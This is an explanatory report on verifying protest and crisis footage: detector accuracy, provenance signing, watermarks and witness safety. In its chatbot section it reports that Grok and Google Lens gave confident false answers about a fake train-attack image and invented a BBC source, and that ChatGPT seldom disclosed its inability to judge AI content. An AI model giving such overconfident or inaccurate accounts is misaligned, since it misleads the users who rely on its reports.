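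Even a correct note may never appear. In the health study, 87.9% of notes did not get enough votes for a verdict. Fair Observer, in an opinion article that promotes a verification product, cites a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that notes attached within one to 12 hours cut the growth in reposts by 49.6%, while notes attached after about two days cut it by only 6.2%. For half of the misleading AI videos with a note, the first note was written at least 11.3 hours after the post, which left little or none of the first 12 hours for voting.

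Stock markets can react before an image or video has been checked. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recounts how, in May 2023, a fabricated still image of an explosion near the Pentagon coincided with a brief movement in prices before official denials took hold. The paper recommends combining checks on a file's origin with independent checks on the event. In the Pentagon case, a call to someone who could see the building would have been enough to disprove the image.

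### Shutdowns, darkness and anonymous witnesses

The workflow depends on people posting soon after they film, which Iran's internet shutdown disrupted from 8 January 2026. Until then, Sardarizadeh's team had tracked new protest videos daily, so the first upload date was usually a good guide to the filming date. During the shutdown, some Iranians could connect for half an hour or an hour at a time, and sent whatever their phones had stored. A video that arrived on 15 January could show any night of the previous week. Sardarizadeh told GIJN that the team could still tell recent footage from that of earlier protest movements, but often couldn't establish the exact date.

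Calling people at the scene also becomes difficult, and satellite images are an imperfect replacement. During the later war with Israel and the United States, BBC Verify reported that new restrictions on images from Planet Labs, a major satellite company, had made it harder to follow events in Iran as they happened.

At night, investigators have no sun shadows to measure, and distant buildings appear in phone footage as dark shapes. A lit shop sign or station entrance may still identify the street. Investigators can also wait for daylight and ask someone to photograph the same place, but this takes hours and may put that person at risk.

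Journalists can still verify some material under these conditions. A source the BBC will not describe gave Sardarizadeh's team 392 photographs of bodies from a mortuary in south Tehran, in which the journalists could distinguish 326 people. Many of the bodies had paper labels dated 9 January, and the injuries were consistent with the shootings in verified videos. Parts of the background matched a video from inside the mortuary that the team had already checked. About 28 names were legible, and by publication the journalists had matched five to people whose deaths or burials had appeared on social media.

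Five names out of 326 people is a small share, and anyone can write a date on a piece of paper. The evidence gets its strength from the match with the earlier video and the number of separate details that agree. The BBC described these people only as likely victims of the crackdown, which was what the evidence supported.

Readers can't repeat the most important part of that investigation, because the BBC can't reveal who took the photographs or how the images left Iran. Such sources face danger. Masud Piyahu, who filmed the seated protester in Tehran, received a ten-year sentence. Even geolocation can expose a witness, because a precise match may identify the balcony where someone filmed. A newsroom that withholds the exact position protects that person, but it also gives the authorities an easy reason to call the footage unverified.

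## What AI detectors can and cannot show

An AI detector is software that takes a video or still image and returns a score for how likely it is that AI generated or altered it. It needs only the file, so it would appeal to a newsroom that can't name the source of a clip. In this context, a real clip is one that a camera recorded, even if its caption is false.

### How a detector arrives at a score

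Most detectors are classifiers, programs that sort files into groups. Developers collect many camera recordings and AI-generated clips, label each one, and adjust the program until its scores separate the two groups. Someone then chooses a threshold, such as 50%, and the tool flags every file that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more synthetic clips but also flags more real ones.

Some detectors measure the fine pixel noise that generators leave behind, and others measure how the picture changes from one frame to the next. Still others are built on AI models that process both images and text, and many of these also produce written explanations of their results.

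Nobody tells a detector which differences between real and synthetic video to use, so it may rely on one that has nothing to do with AI. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises and used nine generators to make 16,056 synthetic clips from their opening frames. One detector, Skyra, caught 34% of one generator's clips when their lengths varied and 96% when they all lasted about five seconds. Skyra receives the time of each frame along with the picture. It was 49 percentage points better at catching clips that ended at exactly five seconds, but that gap fell to less than two points when the researchers replaced the times with frame numbers and kept the pictures the same. In Skyra's training data, the five-second length was associated with one of the two labels,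 real or synthetic. A forger could often have avoided detection by trimming the clip.

### Why accuracy falls on footage from emergencies

Each upload to another app compresses a clip and discards fine detail, including the noise that some detectors measure. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured how compression affects detectors, using 10,000 clips, about 70% of them generated or altered with AI. It reports accuracy as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen synthetic clip scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. WaveRep, which looks for noise patterns, scored 0.93 before compression and close to 0.5 after five rounds.

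Darkness and shaky filming cause the opposite error. Phone cameras produce grain in poor light and lose focus on moving crowds, and both can look like a generator's mistakes. D3, a detector that compares frames, wrongly flagged real clips with such camera faults 39 percentage points more often than ordinary real clips. Footage shot while running from tear gas at night is likely to have these faults. Very short clips, like the three-second video in Florida, also give this kind of detector fewer frames to compare.

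A detector may also fail on video from generators that its developers did not have when they trained it. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who works on detection, told the Columbia Journalism Review that detectors go out of date unless their training data keeps up. Seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested had scored AUCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on older collections. On the crisis clips, the seven averaged between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the generator.

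Forgers can make detection harder by animating a real picture, such as a press photograph of a riot. Skyra and a similar detector caught on average 71% of one generator's clips when the generator worked only from a written description, 43% when it also had the first frame of a real video, and 28% when it had the first and last frames.

Ivy-xDetector, which reasons about what a video shows, caught synthetic clips of war, crime, accidents and disasters about a third as often as other synthetic clips. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality and chaotic movement of such clips, which are also typical of real footage of these events. In the other study, adding an invented news badge to recompressed clips reduced the average detection rate from 30% to 14%.

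### When half of the flagged clips are real

A detector with 90% accuracy can be wrong about half of the clips it flags when real clips greatly outnumber synthetic ones. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 clips, 100 of them synthetic, and its detector catches 90% of synthetic clips and wrongly flags 10% of real ones. It flags 90 of the 100 synthetic clips and 90 of the 900 real ones, so 90 of the 180 flagged clips are real.

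If only 10 of 1,000 clips are synthetic, the detector flags 9 of them and 99 of the 990 real ones. Eleven of every twelve flags are then wrong, although the detector's accuracy has not changed.

| Synthetic clips in 1,000 | Synthetic clips flagged | Real clips flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 360 | 60 | 86% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

If s is the share of clips that are synthetic, c the share of synthetic clips a detector catches and w the share of real clips it wrongly flags, the share of its flags that are correct is s × c ÷ (s × c + (1 − s) × w). This share falls as synthetic clips become rarer, so the same detector can be useful to a fact-checker who tests only suspicious clips and harmful to a platform that scans every upload. For example, if 1% of uploads were synthetic and a detector caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 10% of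 real clips, a platform that hid every flagged clip would remove 99 genuine recordings for every nine synthetic ones.

A second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If 100 of 1,000 clips are synthetic and each detector correctly classifies 90% of synthetic clips and 90% of real ones, both would flag 81 synthetic clips and 9 real ones, so 90% of the clips flagged by both would be synthetic. But grain or heavy compression can mislead both detectors, and then the second result adds little.

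### Accuracy on crisis footage in 2026

No detector in the recent tests on crisis footage comes near 90% accuracy. Detectors scored higher in earlier tests, but those tests were easier. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, by Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), which used media that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024, the best commercial tool classified 78% of videos correctly. The researchers removed videos without realistic faces, so the test would not have included a burning building with nobody in view. For still images from the same collection, the best commercial tool reached 82%. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) reached 81% by tuning a simple published method better.

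For the crisis clips of 2026, Liang and colleagues set each of the seven detectors to flag 5% of real clips. The detectors caught an average of 2.8% to 7.5% of the synthetic clips, depending on the generator, while flagging clips at random would have caught 5%. Detectors also do poorly on footage without explosions or crowds. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested leading detectors on 2,420 synthetic clips of single people giving speeches, statements and interviews, and the detectors performed close to chance.

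Liu and colleagues tested 18 detectors, and none caught more than 15% of the synthetic clips when set to flag 1% of the real ones. The next table applies their results for five detectors, at the developers' settings, to 1,000 clips, 100 of them synthetic.

| Detector | Synthetic clips flagged (of 100) | Real clips flagged (of 900) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | 11.9 | 4.5 | 73% |
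| Skyra-RL | 27.5 | 22.5 | 55% |
| Ivy-xDetector | 13.8 | 48.6 | 22% |
| D3 | 73.9 | 395.1 | 16% |
| FIRE | 100 | 900 | 10% |

FIRE flags every clip, so it can't distinguish synthetic clips from real ones. A flag from WaveRep is fairly strong evidence that a clip is synthetic, because it raises the chance from 10% to 73%. Without a flag, the chance falls only to 9%, so an editor learns almost nothing from a low score on a doubtful clip.

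These figures come from research detectors. Commercial detectors may be better, but they have had no comparable test on crisis video. Early in 2026, journalists ran more than 1,000 scans on over a dozen detectors and chatbots for The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026). Few of the tools could analyse video. Those that could gave mixed results on synthetic clips but did well on real ones. Most of the tools failed to detect that the White House had altered a photograph of a woman arrested in Minneapolis.

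The best figures for commercial tools concern still images. In a test for NewsGuard, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) ran 15 authentic photographs from the Iran war through five products. On average, the tools wrongly flagged 13% of the photographs. ScamAI flagged six, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine flagged none. Fifteen photographs are too few to show that a tool is safe to rely on, since one that wrongly flags a tenth of real photographs would still flag none of the 15 about one time in five.

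Blachez and colleagues then used AI to change what the photographs showed, for example by adding smoke over a nuclear site. Sightengine, which had made no mistakes on the originals, caught only five of the 15 altered versions, while AI or Not caught all of them. But when they used AI only to improve the lighting and blur the background, AI or Not flagged 87% of the pictures and Sightengine flagged 27%. A tool that reacts to any trace of AI will flag harmless touch-ups, but making it ignore them may also make it miss a fabricated fire.

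### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

When public tools fail, some journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups can turn to WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which began work in March 2023. More than forty experts donate their time or software to it. Its cases include suspected synthetic video, altered stills, leaked audio and real recordings that someone has called fake.

Some material reaches the experts in very poor condition. In June 2025 they received a clip of Israeli strikes on Borhan Street in Tehran that somebody had made by filming a monitor playing security footage. According to Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, filming the monitor had removed the traces that detectors need. The clip was also hard to check because it showed an explosion, and many detectors analyse faces.

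In Georgia, an AI detector flagged a video presented as evidence against protesters. Experts found that the detector had reacted to blurred areas and a red circle, ordinary edits made to direct attention to part of the picture. If a court had relied on the score, it might have thrown out the recording as an AI fake. That mistake would have helped the protesters, so false dismissals don't always favour the state.

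Experts find it harder to show that a recording is authentic than that it is fake, since a lack of AI traces proves little. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of one of his speeches as a deepfake. According to *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025), the best evidence that the video was real was that several cameras had filmed the event, with a large crowd and a sign language interpreter present.

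WITNESS uses the term "detection equity gap" for the difference between how well tools perform in the laboratory and where people need them most. Some tools could not process an audio clip in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. Others gave uncertain results on a video of a Ghanaian politician, partly because the video was compressed and partly because darker skin like his was rare in their training data. In Mexico, journalists ran two versions of a still image of the president with a drug lord through public detectors, and one tool flagged the original. The Force's specialists reached a clear answer with better tools. Cost also matters, since some free services start charging once they have many users.

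These are cases that fact-checkers could not settle themselves, so they can't show how often detectors fail on ordinary material. They do show which failures matter, and WITNESS drew on them for its TRIED benchmark. The six criteria in *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak (2025), come down to these questions:

- Does the tool work on compressed, low-resolution and unfamiliar material?
- Does it explain its result and state its limits, instead of returning only a number?
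- Can the intended users afford it, understand it and use it on a poor connection?
- Does it work equally well across languages, skin tones and regions?
- Do its developers keep updating it, and withdraw it when they stop?
- Does it fit into a wider investigation that uses other evidence?

TRIED is a checklist with no pass mark, so a cheap, well-explained detector that catches only 3% of synthetic riot footage could do well on most of it. Its first question matters most in an emergency. An editor can test it by running the detector on ten recent clips that the newsroom has already verified, after sending them through the same apps as the doubtful clip.

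### Chatbots as detectors

Many people ask a chatbot instead of using a dedicated detector. On 1 November 2025 a man stabbed passengers on a train from Doncaster to London, which stopped at Huntingdon. A still image then spread that showed an injured man bleeding in a carriage, surrounded by police and paramedics. It was AI-generated, with garbled lettering on the uniforms and the wrong style of seats. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025) reports that Grok called it "a genuine photo" that matched eyewitness accounts.

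Google Lens, a picture search tool with AI-written summaries, described the same image as a still from a BBC News report and linked to a BBC article that did not contain it. Other searches for the picture produced a police training exercise and a television drama. When Full Fact uploaded stills from a synthetic video of the carriage, Google Lens connected those to the attack too, and added accurate details about the injured.

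The accurate details suggest that the summaries went wrong by matching the picture to a true news story. A real stabbing on a train confirms that such a scene was possible, but not that this picture shows it. Synthetic footage of a real riot will nearly always match a news story too.

Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested three chatbots on 20 videos they had made with OpenAI's Sora and stripped of the visible watermark. They asked each chatbot two questions about each video. Grok failed to identify the video as AI-generated in 95% of the tests, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. OpenAI told them that ChatGPT "does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated", but ChatGPT disclosed this in only 2.5% of its answers. All 20 videos were synthetic, so the test could not measure how often chatbots wrongly label real footage as AI-generated.

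Liang and colleagues tested newer models on both real and synthetic footage. GPT-5.5 accepted more than 99% of the real crisis clips as real but caught only 3% to 4% of the synthetic ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the ten general-purpose models, averaging 63% accuracy across real and synthetic clips, where guessing would give 50%.

Chatbots can also cast doubt on footage whose status is unclear. On 11 February 2026 Fars, a news agency tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, shared a video of a pro-government rally in Ilam, a mainly Kurdish province where security forces had shot protesters a month earlier. According to The New Region's *IRGC-affiliated media denies alleged doctoring of pro-Iranian gov’t protest video* (2026), users asked Grok about the video. Grok described signs of editing and repeated sections, "like mirroring the crowd", which AI or simple software could have produced,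 but did not call the video entirely AI-generated. X users attached a note describing the footage as modified.

Fars replied that hostile groups had called the video AI-generated. That is a stronger claim than Grok's, which was that the crowd had been mirrored, and Fars did not address the mirroring. Grok's answer doesn't prove the crowd was mirrored, given its record of errors. Anyone with the video could check by looking for marchers who appear twice, once reversed.

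### Detector results as ammunition

People who want to discredit real footage can cite a detector's mistake. In March 2026, X users shared a result from the detector Hive that gave a 96.9% probability that Netanyahu's genuine café video was AI-generated. According to Blachez and colleagues, a filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background and misled the tool. The score measured how closely the file resembled Hive's examples of AI-generated video. The chance that the scene was invented also depends on how common fakes are among such videos.

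People also misuse forensic methods, as in the attack on the New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran. The Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute posted an Error Level Analysis, which saves a picture again with compression and maps how much each part changes, because a pasted-in area may change differently from its surroundings. The group used a screenshot, so the analysis also picked up the screenshot's own compression marks. The group also posted a "normal map", a tool from 3D graphics that turns changes in brightness into colours and can't detect AI. The journalist Craig Silverman, quoted in Tech Policy Press, calls such displays "forensic cosplay".

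The X user who posted the dubious heatmaps of the Niloofar Square photographs also cited answers from Gemini and ChatGPT as evidence. Nikos Sarris, one of the specialists who doubted the heatmaps, noted that detectors of AI-generated images usually assess the whole picture, so bright patches on particular spots made little sense. Even a genuine detector might not have settled the dispute, because Kouchari had heavily edited the published versions, and filters of that kind may contain AI tools that cause a detector to flag the image.

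Few viewers can tell a sound analysis from a bad one, and Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* warns that the crowd may lack the scepticism that these tools require. In NewsGuard's test, at least six of the 15 authentic war photographs were labelled "AI-generated" by at least one of the five tools. Someone who wanted to discredit one of those six could try each tool and post the screenshot that suited them. A single score is therefore weak evidence unless the person citing it states which other tools they tried, what those returned, and which copy of the file they used.

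## What provenance records and watermarks can settle

Provenance records and watermarks rely on information that a camera maker, an editing program or an AI company deliberately adds to a file, whereas a detector has to estimate where the file came from. A provenance record lists the file's origin and what people have done to it since.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group backed by Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and others, publishes the main standard for provenance. Records in this format, called content credentials, are cryptographically signed and attached to a file.

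### How a file gets its credentials

A camera that supports the standard goes through these steps when someone takes a picture, and an editing program or AI generator does much the same when it saves a file:

1. It lists facts about the file, such as the camera model, the time or the editing tool. The standard's term for each fact is an "assertion".
2. It calculates a hash, a number worked out from the contents of the file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. A common type of hash has about 10^77 possible values, so two different files will practically never share one.
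3. It combines the assertions and the hash into a claim, and signs the claim with a private key, which is a secret number.
4. It attaches the assertions, the claim and the signature to the file. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, calls this bundle a manifest.

Later, a viewer's software recalculates the hash, compares it with the signed one, and checks the signature using the public key that matches the private key. An editing program that supports the standard adds its own manifest, so the file builds up a signed history.

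A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, shows how anyone can check a signature that only one party can make. The signer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign a file whose hash is 4, the signer multiplies seven 4s together, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, a viewer multiplies three 16s together, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder, 4, matches the hash. If someone has altered the file so that its hash is 5, the remainder no longer matches. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, which is meant to make it impractical to work out the secret number from the public ones.

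The viewer also needs to know whose key it is. The standard handles this with digital certificates, which C2PA (2025) describes as the same technology that protects websites. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular company or product. C2PA keeps a list of approved authorities that all checking software must recognise. If a certificate comes from an authority outside the list, the signature may be mathematically correct, but there is no basis for trusting the signer.

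### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed this file and its recorded history, and that nobody has changed the file since. The signer is normally the maker of the camera or program, and the signature does not have to name the user.

A camera's signature does not prove that the scene was genuine or that the caption is true. Actors can stage a beating in front of a camera that signs its footage, and a signed clip can be as misleading as the real footage of cheering crowds at the Gaza aid site. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the page for its signing service, states that the service does not check whether "what the photo is claimed to show is true".

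A camera can record a screen that is showing a fake, and the signature on the picture will be valid because the camera did take it. Sony says its cameras can tell a real three-dimensional subject from a flat image.

Credentials would be most useful against recycled footage, which made up most of the misleading video from the French unrest. If the film of the Nike store robbery in Los Angeles had carried a signed timestamp from November 2023, any viewer could have quickly seen that the caption was wrong. But people who relabel old clips have no reason to keep the record, and a missing record doesn't stand out because most clips online don't have one. Credentials therefore help people show that their footage is real more than they help stop deception.

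### Which cameras sign

By late 2026 several manufacturers sold devices that sign pictures, but with restrictions that matter at a protest. Goldman (2025) reports that Google's Pixel 10 phones support the standard. The other rows of the table come from the manufacturers themselves: Apple (2026), Canon (2026) and Sony.

| Device | What it offers | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 phones | C2PA support, announced in September 2025 | Only this and later models |
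| Canon EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II cameras | C2PA signing and certificates for news organisations, from May 2026 | At first only in Europe, the Middle East and Africa |
| Sony α and FX cameras | C2PA signing for photographers | Still images only; $24.99 a year for the licence |
| Apple iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | Apple's own system, Reference Image, from September 2026 | Still images only; off unless the user chooses it; from $1,199 |

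Apple did not offer Reference Image in China at launch, citing regulatory requirements, and iPhone users in the European Union could view Reference Images but not take them. A protester in Paris who bought the newest iPhone a month before the riots of 17 October would probably have been unable to sign a photograph with it. No iPhone could sign a video in this mode.

Reference Image is still the most ambitious of these systems. Sam Gregory, who heads WITNESS and whom Apple briefed before the launch, writes in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026) that each camera sensor creates its own key in the factory and never releases the private half. In Reference mode, the sensor signs the raw data before any software has processed it, along with the earliest time the picture could have been taken. A second timestamp, added when the phone can get one, sets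 the latest possible time.

The photographer can then "develop" the picture. The phone sends the signed data to Apple's servers, which check it, process it just enough to make it viewable, and sign the result. The user then has the ordinary photograph, edited or not, and a fixed picture of what the sensor recorded. Apple Security Research describes the guarantee as a real photograph "captured by a real sensor in an iPhone camera", within a known period. The guarantee does not cover what was in front of the lens, and according to Gregory, Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud checks look for photographs of screens.

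### When signing fails

A signature is only as reliable as the device that makes it. In September 2025 Nikon suspended the signing service for its Z6III camera, launched only the month before. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the photographer Adam Horshack had got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. Nikon revoked every certificate it had issued for the service, but the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted the picture. They rejected it when Horshack made them check for revocation.

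The revocation also affected honest photographers, because Nikon told customers that credentials on pictures they had already taken could no longer serve as proof. If one of those pictures had shown a police shooting, the police force could have cited the revoked certificate as if it were evidence of forgery.

In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated image with valid credentials that identified it as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel camera app. The app has C2PA's highest current security rating. Buchanan also published a video that YouTube wrongly labelled as captured with a camera.

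Forging a signature takes effort, so a valid signature is still good evidence that a clip is not the work of an ordinary hoaxer. It is weaker evidence when the suspected forger is a government or intelligence service, which may have the skills and a strong motive to forge one. An editor who receives a signed clip of a massacre should still check it like any other clip.

### Watermarks and the public checking tools

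An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself, whereas credentials are stored beside the picture in the file. In the simplest kind of watermark, the generator raises or lowers each pixel's brightness by one step according to a secret pattern, and the changes are too faint to see. The checking software subtracts the average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies the difference by +1 or −1 according to the same pattern, and adds up the results.

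For a picture with a million pixels whose brightness typically varies by 20 steps, the total is near zero if the picture is unmarked, usually within about 20,000 either way (20 times the square root of a million). If the picture is marked, the total is about a million, 50 times that margin, which could hardly happen by chance. If later processing destroys 95% of the signal, the total falls to 2.5 times the margin. About one unmarked picture in 160 would score that high by chance, so software that must avoid false accusations has to report that it found no watermark.

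Google's watermark, SynthID, is more complex, but the same trade-off applies. According to Google's *SynthID Detector*, the watermark stays detectable through a range of changes, and software can show which parts of a file probably carry it. OpenAI has also adopted SynthID, while Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal.

The European Broadcasting Union compares the companies' public checking tools (EBU, 2026). The table adds details from Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*.

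| Provider | What the public tool accepts | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, video and audio | Recognises only Google's watermarked output; videos under 90 seconds; about ten video checks a day |
| OpenAI | Images and audio | No video; misses output made before the company adopted watermarks |
| Meta | Images, video and audio | Only material from Meta's tools; videos up to 50 MB |
| TikTok | Images and video | Only material from TikTok and its owner's other apps; videos up to 100 MB |

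A checker who doesn't know which generator made a clip has to try each detection tool in turn. Google limits checks to about ten videos a day, so one person with one account would need about three days to check 30 clips from a riot, although some journalists have access to a separate dashboard.

Two cases described earlier show these tools at their most useful. In the fake video of a huge London march, Full Fact found SynthID in both the picture and the sound, including an interview with an angry man in the crowd. The finding about the interview matters because a real interview in front of a synthetic crowd would still have been testimony of a sort. Lee and Summers used Meta's tool in the same way on the clip of flags on the Eiffel Tower.

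A watermark tool would not have exposed the false captions on footage of the robbery in Los Angeles or the street vendors in Madrid. Cameras had recorded both scenes, so a tool working correctly would have found no watermark.

### Why finding nothing proves little

A watermark is strong evidence that someone used AI on a file. Failing to find one is weak evidence that the file is authentic, because the generator may never have added a mark, the generator and the detector may come from different companies, or the mark may have been lost.

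In an invented example, 40 of 100 doubtful clips are synthetic. Half of those 40 come from generators whose watermarks the checker's tool can read, and the mark survives in 14 of those 20. If no real clip carries a mark, all 14 clips that the tool flags are synthetic. Of the 86 clips it doesn't flag, 26 are synthetic, or about 30%. The checker can therefore be almost certain that a flagged clip is synthetic, but the chance that an unflagged clip is synthetic has fallen only from 40% to about 30%.

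If Google's tool finds no SynthID watermark in a file, Google's AI may still have created or edited it. Google's help page says otherwise, but further down it also says that a watermark may go undetected after many alterations.

Ordinary editing can make a watermark undetectable. In July 2026, Reuters tested Meta's detection tool on 40 still images from Meta's own generator, GDN Online reports. The tool recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes*. The article adds that Google and OpenAI also warn that their tools are not foolproof. Siwei Lyu, a detection researcher who had not tested Meta's tool, told Reuters that the effect of such edits depends on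 how a company designs its watermark, according to University at Buffalo's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped* (2026).

The test was small and used stills, so it doesn't show how often Meta's tool would miss a shortened or recompressed video. But a 55% miss rate after one ordinary edit is high enough that editors shouldn't treat a clean result as clearance to publish.

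People can also remove marks deliberately, and some generators never add them. Rules that now require providers to mark their output, such as the EU's, can be enforced only against companies that regulators can find and fine, so people who set out to deceive will prefer tools from other providers.

### One clip from a phone to a repost

If a protester films a police officer hitting someone, using a phone that signs video, the original file holds a complete record. Anyone who checks that file can see that a camera app from a known maker signed it, when it did so, and that nobody has altered the file since.

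The protester sends the clip to a friend through a messaging app. Such apps usually compress video, which produces a new file with a different hash, so the old signature no longer matches even if the app keeps the manifest. Many apps also allow sending the clip as a document, which can deliver an exact copy with its credentials. The published tests of credentials don't include messaging apps, so how often credentials survive this step is unknown.

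In October 2025, for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, Washington Post journalists made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried content credentials, and uploaded it to eight large platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a description that they had to click to read. The wording was "Altered or synthetic content", which did not mention AI.

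The newspaper used one clip to test whether platforms expose a fake. But a platform that discards an AI video's provenance record will probably discard a camera's record too, which would leave nothing to distinguish the protester's clip from a fake.

A later test by Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, had better results. Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools on five platforms that had promised to label such material. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first test the previous October. According to IPTC (2026), a note from the standards body for the news industry, the test took place in March 2026, and LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with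 OpenAI's models.

Indicator counted labels rather than surviving credentials, and a platform can read a record, display a label and still discard the record. All the material came from companies that say they mark their output, so Indicator's results are closer to the best a viewer can expect than to the average. Even on the best platforms, a third of the AI material went unlabelled.

When a stranger saves a protester's clip from one platform and posts it elsewhere with a new caption, the new copy has only the provenance data that the first platform left in it, which is probably none. The Decoder found that even videos saved directly from Sora could lack credentials, depending on how the user saved them.

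By the time the police call the clip fake, the provenance record therefore exists only on the protester's phone and in any exact copies. It can still settle the dispute about the file if the protester is able and willing to hand over the original, because a journalist could compare it with the viral version and show that they match. But the journalist would first have to find the person who filmed, which verification already depends on.

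Some programs avoid the problem by storing the record on a server, separate from the file. This could help a newsroom whose tools can find the server, but Google's Gemini app doesn't read credentials stored this way.

### AI editing in ordinary cameras

Many ordinary phone photographs now combine what the camera recorded with AI edits, so a label that says only "AI" or "real" doesn't fit them. Apple's photo editor can remove objects, extend a picture beyond its edges and change the angle from which it seems to have been taken. Techyes (2026) notes that when the angle changes, the software invents the parts the camera never saw, and that Apple will add AI watermarks to pictures edited with such tools. Apple has said that the SynthID watermark will cover most edited images, depending on the edit, starting with a software update due later in 2026.

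A marcher might use an AI editor to erase a friend's face from a photograph of a police charge before posting it. If the editor adds Google's SynthID watermark, anyone who checks the file will correctly find that AI changed it. Google says a SynthID match means that AI created or edited "all or part" of the file. A ministry that wanted to discredit the photograph could report the match without mentioning that AI may have edited only part of the image.

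In the earlier example of 100 clips, no real clip carried a watermark, so a match meant that the clip was almost certainly synthetic. If harmless editing leaves marks on 5% of the 60 real clips, 3 of the 17 flagged clips are real, and the chance that a flagged clip is synthetic drops to 82%. If it leaves marks on 30% of them, 18 real clips are flagged along with the 14 synthetic ones, and the chance drops to 44%, barely above the 40% that the checker began with. The watermark still reliably shows that AI was used, but AI use is then only weak evidence about whether the event happened.

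Meta faced this problem in 2024. Techyes reports that the company replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI Info" after creators and photographers criticised it, and later moved the new label into a menu for pictures that people had only edited with AI. This is fairer to photographers, but it makes an altered riot picture easier to miss, since someone can add a fake fire to a photo of a real street.

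Alimardani and Rigot argue that credentials should dispel the idea that "AI equals fake" by tracking a file over its whole life. An editing history can do this if it shows which part of the picture changed. Apple's side-by-side comparison does it more directly, because a viewer can see that the original shows the same police charge and one more face. But the original would expose the friend to anyone who saw it, so the marcher has a good reason not to publish it.

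### Witnesses who cannot sign

If signed footage becomes normal, people may start to distrust unsigned footage, and the witnesses who can't sign are often poor, frightened or anonymous. WITNESS was already arguing in May 2020 that systems for proving authenticity must work for everyone, and it later took part in an assessment by C2PA of the harm C2PA's standard could cause.

A missing signature is more suspicious when more genuine witnesses sign their footage. Suppose a newsroom receives 100 real clips and 100 fakes, and no fake is signed. If 2 of the real clips are signed, 98 of the 198 unsigned clips are real, or 49%, so a missing signature is almost no evidence that a clip is fake. If 80 are signed, only 20 of the 120 unsigned clips are real, or 17%, and an editor could reasonably doubt them.

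Those 20 clips might all come from one town where nobody owns a phone that signs its videos. The right comparison is then with other real clips from that town, none of which would be signed, so a missing signature is still no evidence either way. An editor who applies the 17% average to a witness there makes a statistical error that could leave a killing unreported.

The worry that people will dismiss real footage because it is unsigned is still mostly a prediction. Few devices sign video and most platforms tested have discarded credentials, so an unsigned clip is normal. No experiment has tested whether viewers trust unsigned footage less after seeing signed footage. But a missing signature could still help people deny real footage, even though it is weak evidence of fakery. Defenders of Iran's government have already demanded impossible proof of each killing, and they could demand signed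 video too.

#### Proof without a name

Supporters of provenance reply that a signature need not identify anyone. In the C2PA standard, the signature comes from the device or program. A person who wants to be named can add their own, which the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* specification treats as independent of the device's. Apple goes further by putting the same signature on every Reference Image, and its system doesn't use location to verify a picture.

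Human rights groups built tools for this purpose long before phone makers did. About fifteen years ago, after people had repeatedly dismissed real footage from Syria as false, WITNESS and the Guardian Project, a group of developers, began work on what became ProofMode, an app for capturing pictures and video that others can verify. Another app, Tella, lets witnesses encrypt what they record. Alimardani and Rigot recommend both because the witness controls which identifying data to share with the evidence. For example, the witness could give a newsroom the exact time and place but publish only the date.

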